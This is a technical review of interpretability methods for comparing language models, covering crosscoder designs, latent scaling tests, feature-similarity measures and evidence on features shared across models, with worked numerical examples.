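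One possible explanation is that two latents labeled "shared" can together act as one dense-only latent. Suppose a designated latent adds v to both models, and another latent adds v to the dense model and −v to the mixture-of-experts model. Each has a Δ of 0.5 and the label "shared", but when they fire together with equal strength, they add 2v to the dense model and nothing to the other. Chaudhari and colleagues did not test whether this happens. If it does, even a correct account of what a shared set contributes could include features that only one model has.

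### Deciding in advance which model may use a latent

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken build the division between shared and model-specific features into the crosscoder's design. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using dictionaries of 131,072 latents. Of the standard crosscoder's 500 most Qwen-leaning latents, at least half still had a Llama direction more than a fifth as long as their Qwen direction. By the cut-offs that Minder and colleagues used for Gemma, the whole dictionary would therefore have at most 250 Qwen-only latents.

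The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its latents into three groups before training: I_A for model A, I_B for model B and I_S for both. In the comparison of Llama with Qwen, each model had 6,553 latents of its own, about 5 per cent of the dictionary, and the other 117,966 were available to both. A latent in I_A gets its firing value only from model A's activation and contributes only to model A's reconstruction, so its direction in model B is exactly zero.

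The loss adds the two models' reconstruction errors and a small term for unused latents:

loss = Σ_x [‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖²] + α·L_aux, where

ĥ_A = b(A) + Σ_{j in I_A or I_S} f_j(x)·d_j(A)

ĥ_B = b(B) + Σ_{j in I_B or I_S} f_j(x)·d_j(B).

L_aux trains latents that have stopped firing to reconstruct what the active ones missed, and α is 0.03. BatchTopK limits how many latents fire, so the loss needs no penalty on firing. Latents in I_A do not contribute to ĥ_B, so model B's reconstruction error cannot train them to represent both models.

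Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. Of these, 102 were exclusive to one model, 51 to each. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to model B's concept directions. They generated 800 million pairs of activations and averaged the results over five random seeds. They counted a concept as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

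The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when there were fewer latents than concepts, which is probably usual with real models. All three crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the dedicated design. This is more direct evidence of a bias towards sharing than firing rates alone.

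The comparison with designated latents is less informative because the test put that method at a disadvantage. Designated latents must have the same direction in both models, but the random transformation gave each shared concept a different direction in model B. The method was originally for models with closely related activations.

The gain in recall generally came with more false positives. Some latents in the exclusive groups represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Because the size of each group is fixed in advance, a group can have more latents than there are exclusive features to learn, and the spare latents can still reduce the error by representing something that both models have. In the comparison of Llama with Qwen, both exclusive groups had latents for hacking instructions and medical misinformation, which Jiralerspong and Bricken regard as possible errors of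 this kind.

The group size also affected which latents appeared. When each model's group was 1 per cent of the dictionary, Qwen's contained a broad latent for Chinese government control but no separate ones for Hong Kong or Taiwan. At 5 per cent, each of those topics had its own latent in two of three training runs.

Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false positives worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. Each false positive is a shared feature placed in an exclusive group, so it makes a list of universal features incomplete but doesn't put anything false on it. Moving features that belong to only one model out of the shared group should make the list more accurate.

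But the design doesn't guarantee that. Both models can use the latents in I_S, but neither has to, and two different features can still merge there. Shared latents from the two designs scored nearly the same on the researchers' test of whether a latent's steering effect transfers. The measurable improvement was in the exclusive groups.

### Agreement by construction

The dedicated design leaves another property of the crosscoder unchanged. A latent in the shared group has one firing value for both models, so the models cannot disagree about when it fires. Jiralerspong and Bricken's encoder computes a number from each model's activation and averages the two before deciding which latents fire. In the following invented example, a latent fires whenever the number is positive:

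| Token | Number from A | Number from B | Joint firing value | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the latent's firing in A and in B is 1 when computed from the joint value and −0.33 when computed from the separate values. Any latent that ever fires has a correlation of 1 under the joint value, so agreement in the joint values is not evidence that the models share the feature.

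A crosscoder can leave a feature out of the shared set, even if both models have it, when the feature tends to fire on different inputs in each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made synthetic data in which both models had the same pool of features, but some features rarely appeared in both at once. The crosscoder represented those as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. The features in a shared set have therefore already been selected for firing together.

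Giving each model its own firing values removes only part of the problem if one rule still chooses which latents fire for every model. Suppose a latent fires on 1 token in 100, always in both models together, and its values are spread evenly between 1 and 3 in each. If the values in one model are unrelated to those in the other, their correlation is zero among the tokens where the latent fires. Over all tokens, however, the correlation is about 0.92, because both values are zero on the same 99 tokens in 100.

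Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their dictionary for four language models, where a joint vote can select the latents. They remedy it by having each model's encoder select latents from that model's activation alone before comparing the selections. This change reversed the order of two dictionaries ranked by firing correlation.

An encoder that has always relied on several models may select latents poorly on its own, so switching off one model's input at test time isn't enough. During training, Ognev and colleagues therefore have one randomly chosen model select the latents for all four about half the time, and otherwise have the models vote.

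Training can still push the separate encoders towards agreement, and Ognev and colleagues say it does so for two of their three measures of sharing. But an encoder that receives only model B's activation cannot keep matching model A on new text unless B's activation contains the necessary information. Agreement between the encoders' separate choices is therefore evidence that the information is present in each model, which a joint firing value cannot provide. It does not show that the two models use the information in the same way.

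## Latent scaling: testing one latent in the other model

A crosscoder can merge two different features into one latent labeled "shared". It can also make the opposite mistake and assign a feature that both models have to only one of them. Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to catch this second mistake. The test measures how much of a latent the other model's activations contain, so each latent gets its own score. With some care, it can also test latents labeled "shared".

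### How a common feature comes to look exclusive

Minder and colleagues identified two faults in crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty. They call one of them complete shrinkage, and it comes from the penalty on decoder lengths. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, described a simpler version of it in dictionaries for a single model. Suppose a feature is either absent or present with strength g, and the dictionary reproduces it with strength a. If c is the weight of the sparsity penalty, the loss when the feature is present is

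(g − a)² + c·a,

which is smallest at a = g − c/2. The dictionary therefore underestimates the feature by c/2, and drops it altogether if g is below c/2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call this systematic underestimation "shrinkage", and they designed a different kind of autoencoder to avoid it.

The L1 crosscoder's penalty adds the two decoder lengths, so shrinkage affects each model separately. In an invented example, the penalty weight is 1, and a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model on the same tokens. The crosscoder reproduces it with strength 0.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The latent's base decoder then has zero length, so the latent is labeled "chat-only" even though the base model also has the feature. The feature remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

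The other fault is latent decoupling, in which other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models and is active on the same tokens. It can be represented by one shared latent, or by a base-only and a chat-only latent together. Both options produce the same reconstructions, and they incur the same penalty because the penalty adds the two lengths. The L1 loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent.

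Minder and colleagues found likely cases of decoupling in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma. In 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent, the chat-only latent's chat direction and the base-only latent's base direction had a cosine above 0.9. In some pairs, the two latents often fired strongly together, as decoupling predicts. But in about 60 per cent of the pairs, they fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text.

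The BatchTopK crosscoder should suffer less from both faults. It doesn't penalise decoder lengths, so it doesn't push a weak base direction to zero. It also limits how many latents fire, which favours a single shared latent over a pair of twins. But if a concept is sometimes active in only one model, avoiding duplication takes three latents (one shared and one for each model) instead of two, and the dictionary may not have room for them.

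### Fitting one latent to two models

If a latent's feature is missing from the base model, adding the latent's contribution should not help to explain the base model's activations. Latent scaling checks this by finding the multiple β of the contribution that fits best. For latent j and inputs x₁ to x_n, β minimises

Σ_i ‖β·f_j(x_i)·d_j − h(x_i)‖².

Here h is the activation of the model under test, and d_j is the latent's chat direction, whichever model that is. Multiplying out the square gives

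β²·‖d_j‖²·Σ_i f_j(x_i)² − 2β·Σ_i f_j(x_i)·[d_j·h(x_i)] + a term without β.

The graph of this expression against β is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

β = Σ_i f_j(x_i)·[d_j·h(x_i)] / (‖d_j‖²·Σ_i f_j(x_i)²).

The term in square brackets is the dot product of the direction and the activation. If the direction has length 1, this is the activation's projection, or how far the activation extends along that direction. The formula can be computed from running totals alone, so it is easy to compute over millions of tokens.

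Suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 and firing values of 0, 2 and 4 on three tokens. The base model's projections are 1, 1 and 2, and the chat model's are 1, 2 and 4. Then

β_base = (0×1 + 2×1 + 4×2) / (0² + 2² + 4²) = 10/20 = 0.5

β_chat = (0×1 + 2×2 + 4×4) / 20 = 20/20 = 1.0.

The final score is the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat, which is 0.5 here. A value near 0 indicates that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 indicates that it is equally present in both models.

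A ratio of 0.5 can have different causes. Minder and colleagues consider a simple case in which the latent takes the value 0 or 1, and the concept is either absent from the activation or present with strength α. Then β equals α times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. So β is the same whether the base model has the concept at half strength on every token where the latent fires or at full strength on half of those tokens.

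Tokens where the latent does not fire do not affect β. If the base model's projection on the first token were 50 instead of 1, β_base would still be 0.5. The test therefore measures how far the base model has the feature on tokens where the latent fires, not on other tokens. A chat-only latent whose twin fires in different contexts could have a ratio near 0 even though the base model represents the same concept on other text. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that the chat model has begun to use in new places.

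They report that ν correlates strongly with a ratio comparing how much the fitted latent improves each model's reconstruction. This is weaker support than it may appear, because a least-squares fit reduces the squared error by β²·‖d_j‖²·Σf_j², so the ratio of the reductions in the two models is exactly ν². They compared improvements relative to the original errors, so this relationship doesn't hold exactly, but one would still expect a strong correlation.

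The idea of refitting a latent's scale comes from Wright and Sharkey, who used it to repair dictionaries for Pythia-70M. In all but the last layer, the reconstructed activations were on average less than 90 per cent as long as the originals. Wright and Sharkey inserted a scaling factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, then trained these factors without the sparsity penalty. Rescaling alone undid about 16 per cent of the damage that the reconstructions did to the model's predictions, and retraining the decoder as well undid 24 per cent. The factors were largest for latents that fired often but weakly. Minder and colleagues also fitted scales without a penalty, but they fitted them to two models to compare the models.

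### Separating error from reconstruction

A high ν shows that a "chat-only" latent is also present in the base model, but not why the crosscoder missed it. If the cause was complete shrinkage, the base model's part of the latent should be in the reconstruction error, and if it was decoupling, that part should be in the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore fit β again, once to the error and once to the reconstruction, instead of to the full activation.

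For the reconstruction, the target is the crosscoder's complete output for model m, including latent j:

r_m(x) = Σ_k f_k(x)·d_k(m) + b(m).

For the error, they leave latent j out of the reconstruction before subtracting it:

E_m(x) = h_m(x) − [Σ_{k≠j} f_k(x)·d_k(m) + b(m)].

(Their printed formula omits the brackets and so adds b, but their definition of the reconstruction error implies that they meant to subtract it.) The error ratio is ν^ε = β^ε_base/β^ε_chat, and the reconstruction ratio is ν^r = β^r_base/β^r_chat.

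The subtracted reconstruction leaves out latent j, so that latent's contribution stays in E_m. Otherwise, a latent that the crosscoder reconstructed perfectly in the chat model would have a β^ε_chat of 0, and the ratio would be meaningless.

The projections from the earlier example can be split as follows, if the latent's base direction has zero length:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
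| Firing value | 0 | 2 | 4 | |
| Base activation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Base reconstruction | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Base error target | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Chat activation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Chat reconstruction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Chat error target | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1.2 |

In the base model the two parts add up to the whole, 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, because β is proportional to the projections. In the chat model they add up to 2.0 instead of 1.0, because the latent's own contribution is counted twice, in the reconstruction and in the error target. With the ordinary reconstruction error, whose projections are 0, 0 and 1, the β for the error would be 0.2 and the sum would be 1.0.

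The ratios do not add up in the same way. The reconstruction ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the error ratio is 0.1/1.2 ≈ 0.08. They sum to 0.58, while ν is 0.5. The ratios have different denominators, so they can't be read as shares of ν. In this example, most of the latent's presence in the base model is in the reconstruction, which suggests decoupling.

### L1 and BatchTopK compared

Minder and colleagues computed both ratios for all 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder, using 50 million tokens from the crosscoder's training data. They counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5 and its error ratio was below 0.2. Most of the latents did not meet both thresholds. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as a sample of shared latents, and some had error ratios of about 0.5.

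The BatchTopK crosscoder gave only 134 latents the label "chat-only", and nearly all passed. To compare equal numbers of latents from the two crosscoders, the researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference, most of which fall short of the chat-only cut-off. At every threshold they tried, more BatchTopK latents than L1 latents had both ratios below it. BatchTopK therefore finds more chat-specific latents, although far fewer of its latents are labeled chat-only.

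In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative norm difference also correlated with the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87). A high norm difference should go with low ratios, so these figures are presumably absolute values. Minder and colleagues conclude that decoder lengths are a valid guide to chat-specific latents in this crosscoder.

The correlation with the error ratio is partly built in, however. If training has minimised squared error and nothing else, no change to a latent's base direction can reduce the error further. It follows that Σ f_j(x)·e_base(x) = 0, where e_base is the ordinary reconstruction error, so e_base adds nothing to β. The same holds for the chat model, which leaves

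ν^ε = (cosine between the two directions) × ‖d_j(base)‖/‖d_j(chat)‖.

The base direction of a chat-only latent is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, so by this formula its error ratio is at most 0.2. Real training only approximates this, because it stops early and includes a term for unused latents. Still, the low error ratios of BatchTopK's chat-only latents mostly confirm that the crosscoder has no penalty on length. The reconstruction ratio is a more independent check, because this argument doesn't rule out other latents reconstructing the same feature.

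Other results support the test. In the L1 crosscoder, language models' descriptions were less accurate for latents whose ratios indicated the strongest effects of the two faults. The same ratios could also be used to pick out the L1 latents that closed more of the KL gap. The arithmetic of the fit does not guarantee either result. The error ratio was also higher for L1 latents that fired more often (rank correlation 0.83). This pattern resembles what Wright and Sharkey found for frequent latents in a single model.

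Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two pairs of Llama models and on two models with narrower training, one for reasoning and one for medicine. They counted a latent labelled as exclusive to the finetuned model as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Finetuned model | L1: labelled | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 0.7% |
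| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |

The L1 penalty made the decoder lengths misleading in every pair. The results for BatchTopK are good but less uniform, with 13 false labels out of 97 in the larger Llama model. The reported number of false labels is zero for the two narrower models because no latents were labeled. The ratios still identified some latents in those two models. In the medical comparison, 158 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.6, compared with 35 L1 latents.

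Narrow training may have left something for a dictionary to find even when no latents are labelled. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a crosscoder for narrow training and reports that one to three latents per model were typically enough to recover the directions behind the new behaviour.

The faults also appeared in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently, with an L1 penalty, on the same Gemma models. It has 265 chat-only latents by Minder and colleagues' cut-offs. Nearly 18 per cent of them had reconstruction ratios within the central 95 per cent of the range for shared latents, and their error ratios were even higher than in the original L1 crosscoder.

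Removing the bias towards sharing is not enough to reduce the number of false exclusive latents. Minder and colleagues also tried letting each model select its latents separately, so that shared latents would have no advantage. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise.

### Turning the test on shared latents

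Minder and colleagues used shared latents mainly to find out what ratios to expect when both models have a feature. The same formula can test whether a particular latent labeled "shared" is in fact shared. If latent 4,217 represents the same feature in both models, in the same direction and on the same tokens, its ratio should be close to 1.

The ratio can reveal a mistake that decoder lengths can't. In the earlier example, a latent merges questions in the chat model with polite requests in the base model. Its two directions could be equally long but at right angles. Latent scaling measures the question direction in both models. If nothing else in the base activation has a component in that direction, β_base is 0 and so is the ratio. If the two directions were opposite, the ratio would be −1.

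Many shared latents can be poorly aligned, even between a model and its finetune. In the L1 crosscoder, 90 per cent of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9, compared with only 61 per cent in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where about 24,000 were less aligned. BatchTopK's clear advantage for exclusive latents therefore doesn't show that its shared latents are more trustworthy. Minder and colleagues discarded the few chat-only latents with a negative β_base, 47 for L1 and none for BatchTopK. In a test of shared latents, negative values are worth keeping and reporting because they may be the clearest cases of disagreement.

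The error and reconstruction ratios are less useful for a latent with a substantial base direction. The base error target includes the latent's own base contribution. If the directions have lengths 1.8 and 2.0 and a cosine of 0.95, this contribution alone gives a β of 0.95 × 1.8/2.0 ≈ 0.86, so a high error ratio mostly repeats information already in the decoder directions. The plain ratio ν is a better test because its target is the model's real activation, which does not depend on the crosscoder.

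The firing values still come from both models together. One way to avoid this is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on one model and use its latents instead. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* did this with the chat model, counting latents as chat-specific if ν was at most 0.3, and found many more of them than with the crosscoder. For shared latents, the advantage of this design is that the other model cannot influence when the latent fires. Testing in the opposite direction, with latents from the base model's autoencoder, would show whether the base model also has the feature in places where the chat model does not.

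A feature that is the same in both models can still have a ratio other than 1. If all the base model's activations were 10 per cent shorter, the ratio would be 0.9, and Minder and colleagues did observe larger activations in the chat model. Dividing each model's activations by their typical size would remove this difference. The published cut-offs are meant to identify chat-specific latents, so they don't help to decide how close to 1 is close enough. To decide that, an experimenter would need to compare the ratio with those of unrelated latents that fire about as often and as strongly.

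### High ratios without a shared feature

A low ratio is good evidence that two closely related models do not have the same feature on the same tokens. A high ratio is weaker evidence that they do, because the activation can have a component along the latent's direction for other reasons.

One reason is that a correlated feature can raise β in both models. Suppose the chat model has a feature for polite requests that the base model lacks, while both models have a feature for questions. The directions of these two features have a cosine of 0.6. When the latent for polite requests fires, with value 1, the question feature is present 90 per cent of the time, with strength 5. The question feature therefore adds 0.6 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.7 to β in both models. The polite-request feature adds another 1 in the chat model, so β is 2.7 in the base model and 3.7 in the chat model. The ratio is 0.73, although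 the base model has no feature for polite requests.

Minder and colleagues expected correlated features to raise β_base, and they introduced the ratio to allow for this. Dividing by β_chat reduces the effect, since β_base alone would be 2.7, but doesn't remove it. The effect is greatest for weak latents that fire alongside strong features.

Training can also mix correlated features into a single latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that a sparse autoencoder with fewer latents than the model has features will merge components of correlated features. They consider both conditions, too few latents and correlated features, almost certain in language models. A latent for polite requests may therefore have a direction that partly represents questions, and the base model would match that part. Fitting several latents at once could separate their effects, but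 the estimates become unreliable if the latents nearly always fire together.

A constant offset has a similar effect. A model's activations may share a large component that is the same for every token. If this offset has a projection of 1 on the latent's direction, it adds

(0×1 + 2×1 + 4×1)/20 = 0.3

to β in the example with firing values 0, 2 and 4. Suppose the feature is completely absent from the base model and has a β of 1 in the chat model. With the offset in both models, the ratio is 0.3/1.3 ≈ 0.23 instead of 0:

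| Offset in both models | β_base | β_chat | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 |

An offset distorts β more when the latent fires weakly. If the firing values were 0, 0.2 and 0.4, an offset of 1 would add 3 to β instead of 0.3.

Subtracting each model's average activation first removes nearly all of the offset for a latent that fires rarely. Researchers often do this when training crosscoders, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, but the published formula for latent scaling uses uncentered activations. The reconstruction ratio has the same weakness because the reconstruction includes the constant b. Subtracting the overall average doesn't remove an offset that occurs only on certain tokens. For example, if all template tokens share a component, a latent that fires only on them will pick it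 up in both models.

The ratio also doesn't show whether either model uses what its activations contain. A direction could be present at full strength in the base model's activations and still have no effect on its later layers. In Usama and Chang's experiments, for example, information about correctness could be read from the activations, but removing it rarely changed the answers. Testing whether a latent matters in each model requires an intervention in each.

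Two models can also have the same directions but activate them at different rates. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, studied small student models that learn from a stronger teacher's scores of their own answers. They trained crosscoders on the student before distillation, the student after distillation and the teacher. The student's decoder directions were almost identical before and after distillation, so comparing them could not reveal what had changed. Nor could the joint firing values, because they don't show which model made a latent fire.

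Yu and colleagues put one student's activation in both students' places in the encoder's input, kept the teacher's activation fixed, and then repeated this with the other student. Any difference in firing must come from the students, since everything else is the same. They found it unreliable to give the encoder only one student's activation and leave the other student's place empty. The two students' activations differed by only 7 to 12 per cent, so the crosscoder had learned how to respond to the two together but not to each separately.

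In three settings, more than 98 per cent of frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20 per cent. A few changed more, including a latent for the word "Wait" that fired 35 per cent less often after training in one setting. Small shifts like these can affect behaviour. In a further experiment, some student models were first trained on the teacher's answers. Yu and colleagues copied the resulting changes in firing into a student that had skipped this step, and its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 18.6 to 21.3 per cent. Applying the same changes to the wrong latents did not help. So even if every latent had a ratio near 1, the two models might not use their shared features equally.

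### Models without common axes

Latent scaling measures the base model's activation along a direction from the chat model. This makes sense only if the two models share the same axes. A base model and its finetune roughly do, but this may not hold for every latent after extensive training.

Models trained separately do not share a coordinate system for their activations. If their activations differ in width, the dot product between one model's direction and the other's activation is undefined. If the widths match, even a feature with an exact counterpart in the other model would probably have a ratio near 0, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. For such models, a low ratio is therefore not evidence against a shared feature.

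A learned map between the models could supply common axes. Jiralerspong and Bricken, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a linear map T that predicts one model's activations from the other's. They used it to carry over a latent's direction and then steered both models to compare the effects. For latent scaling, one would look for the mapped direction T(d_j) in the second model's activations:

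β_B = Σ_i f_j(x_i)·[T(d_j)·h_B(x_i)] / (‖T(d_j)‖²·Σ_i f_j(x_i)²).

β_B depends on the length of the mapped direction. If T gives the right direction but half the correct length, β_B doubles. Comparing the lengths of the fitted contributions, β times the length of the direction, avoids this problem.

A more serious difficulty is that T learns from correlations. If questions and polite requests nearly always occur together, a map trained on that text may send the direction for one to the direction for the other, which would produce a high ratio. Testing on text where the two features occur separately would expose some of these errors. A low ratio is also ambiguous, because the map may be poor. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claims to representations even when the map is good. The second model may have no direction that corresponds to the latent under a linear map and still be able to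 use the concept.

Another option is to fit each model with its own crosscoder direction, d_j(A) for model A and d_j(B) for model B. This does not require common axes or equal widths, but it is a much weaker test. Each direction was already trained to reconstruct its model's activations from the joint firing values, so both values of β should be close to 1 unless other features interfere. A latent that merges questions in model A with polite requests in model B would therefore pass with a ratio of about 1.

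## Three senses in which two latents can be the same

Latent scaling tests for one latent's direction in another model's activations. But a latent also has a firing pattern and an effect on the output, and two latents can match in one respect and differ in another. Suvorikova and colleagues define a similarity for each of the three and show how these similarities are related. They compare dictionaries that describe the same activations of one model and differ only in random seed, so their definitions need some adjustment before they apply to two models.

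### Direction, firing and effect

Let every decoder direction have length 1, with the firing values rescaled to compensate. For latent j in one dictionary and latent k in the other, the direction similarity is the cosine

s_dir(j, k) = d_j · d_k.

The firing similarity compares the two latents' firing values over many tokens:

s_fire(j, k) = E[f_j·f_k] / √(E[f_j²]·E[f_k²]),

where E is the average over tokens. Suppose latent j has the values 0, 2 and 4 on three tokens, and latent k has 0, 2 and 1. The products add up to 8 and the squares to 20 and 5, so the similarity is 8/√(20 × 5) = 0.8. An ordinary correlation would subtract the averages first and give 0.5. For latents that rarely fire, the two measures nearly agree.

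For the effect similarity, let F be the rest of the model, which turns an activation h into a score for every possible next token. Removing latent j changes these scores by

e_j(x) = F(h(x) − f_j(x)·d_j) − F(h(x)),

and the similarity is

s_eff(j, k) = E[e_j·e_k] / √(E‖e_j‖²·E‖e_k‖²).

This measure is 1 if removing one latent changes the scores in the same way as removing the other on every token, apart from a constant factor, and −1 if the changes are opposite.

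### Direction and firing are independent

Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two constructions that direction similarity and firing similarity do not constrain each other. In one, every activation is z·g, where g is a fixed direction and the strength z varies. Two latents both have direction g. One fires with value z when z is at most 2, and the other fires with value z when z is above 2, so together they reproduce every activation exactly. Their direction similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their firing similarity is 0.

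In the other construction, the activation is z·(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are at right angles. Two latents fire with value z on every token, one with direction g₁ and the other with g₂. The reconstruction is again exact, but now the firing similarity is 1 and the direction similarity is 0.

Trained dictionaries may not contain many such extreme pairs. Training would discourage the second pair, since a single latent pointing midway between g₁ and g₂ could replace both latents. The two measures still differ greatly in practice. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five dictionaries on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories. Only about 1 per cent of latents had a partner in another dictionary with a direction similarity of 0.7 or more, but about 30 per cent had a partner with a firing similarity that high. Part of the difference comes from frequent firing. A quarter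 of each dictionary's 64 latents fire on each token, and two unrelated latents that each fire a quarter of the time with a constant value would have a firing similarity of 0.25.

### How effect depends on both

If the rest of the model is linear, F(h) = W·h + c, removing latent j changes the output by −f_j(x)·W·d_j. The vector W·d_j is the same for every token, and only the firing value varies. The average of e_j·e_k is therefore E[f_j·f_k] times the dot product of W·d_j and W·d_k, and dividing by the sizes gives

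s_eff(j, k) = s_fire(j, k) × cos(W·d_j, W·d_k).

With a firing similarity of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.5 between the transformed directions, the effect similarity is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The original directions could have almost any cosine, because W can change the angle between them:

| Firing similarity | Direction similarity | Cosine after W | Effect similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
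| 0.9 | 0.98 | −1 | −0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second row could describe two directions proportional to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) in a model whose later layers ignore the first coordinate. The directions are almost identical, but the later layers use only the second coordinate, where they have opposite signs. In the third row, the directions could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with later layers that respond only to the sum of the coordinates.

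With a linear read-out, the effect similarity cannot exceed the firing similarity. Two latents with very similar effects must therefore also fire similarly, but their directions may differ.

Real models are not linear, so this is an approximation that works best for small changes. Suvorikova and colleagues give the example F(z) = z + K·z³. Its slope at z = 0 is 1, so the estimated change in output from removing a latent of strength 1 is −1, but the actual change is −1 − K. For latents that fire strongly, researchers need to run the ablation instead of relying on the formula.

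For any read-out, two latents that never fire on the same token have an effect similarity of 0, because removing an inactive latent changes nothing. Two latents could therefore have exactly the same effect on different tokens and still score 0. Adding each latent's direction to the same set of activations would compare the directions' effects regardless of when the latents fire.

### Comparing latents across models

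Directions from separately trained models can't be compared without a map between their spaces, but firing values and outputs do not depend on either model's axes. If two models read the same text and split it into the same tokens, the formula for firing similarity applies unchanged. If they also share a vocabulary, so does the formula for effect similarity, with each direction passing through its own model's later layers. For linear read-outs this gives

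s_eff(j, k) = s_fire(j, k) × cos(W_A·d_j, W_B·d_k).

A crosscoder latent always has a firing similarity of 1, so only the cosine can reveal that it merges two different features.

Firing similarity counts only tokens on which both latents fire, which can be too strict. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares the contexts in which latents fire. It represents each latent by the tokens that activate it most strongly, looks up those tokens' activations in a common reference space, and calculates how far one latent's collection of activations would have to move to become the other's. Two latents that fire on different but similar tokens can then be close. The paper develops this method for different layers of one model, but running the same text through two models could link their tokens in the same way.

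### The rotation argument

In the LessWrong forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann (2026) argues that models trained from different random seeds learn the same features in coordinate systems that differ by a random rotation. The evidence comes from a toy bracket-checking model with about 104,000 parameters and from nine training runs of Pythia-70M, whose activations each contain 512 numbers.

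McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one Pythia run and applied it to the activations of the others. From the second block onwards, the reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. McCann then used a single batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two runs' activations (orthogonal Procrustes). After this rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

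The good reconstructions are evidence about the whole dictionary, and the results for single latents are much weaker. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the paper behind the post, also measures the correlation between each latent's firing on one run and on another. Without the rotation, the average correlation in Pythia was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer. With it, the average rose to between 0.25 and 0.44, and between 15 and 51 per cent of latents had correlations above 0.5. The rotation helps, but many latents still fire on different tokens in the two runs.

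A control in the toy model also shows that good reconstruction does not require the right features. The dictionary explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activations, compared with about 98 to 99 per cent for the rotated activations. McCann uses the noise to show how badly the unrotated dictionary did, but the result also means that the dictionary can reconstruct almost anything with that average and covariance.

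The similarity between decoder directions is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between runs. Before any alignment, the average best match between decoder directions in different Pythia runs had a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the runs differed by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. The autoencoders may have started training from the same initial directions, many of which barely moved, in which case we could learn nothing about the models from the high cosines.

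The randomness of the rotation is not evidence of shared features either, because fitting a rotation to two unrelated sets of activations would probably also give a random-looking result. McCann reports several failures, including that the effects of components in one toy model predicted those in another with a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69, far below the preset threshold of 0.99. McCann also says that the argument would be refuted if rotation failed to improve reconstruction in some pair of models with at least 10 billion parameters. That is a lenient test, since the unrotated reconstructions are so poor that even a rough alignment could improve on them.

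Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, provide better evidence that an approximate rotation can carry individual directions from one model to another. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. Steering with the rotated directions was 92 per cent as effective as steering with directions transferred by the best unrestricted linear map. In another test, they took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in a text-only Llama model and rotated it into a Qwen model that processes images. This made the Qwen model report an elephant in a photograph of a dog.

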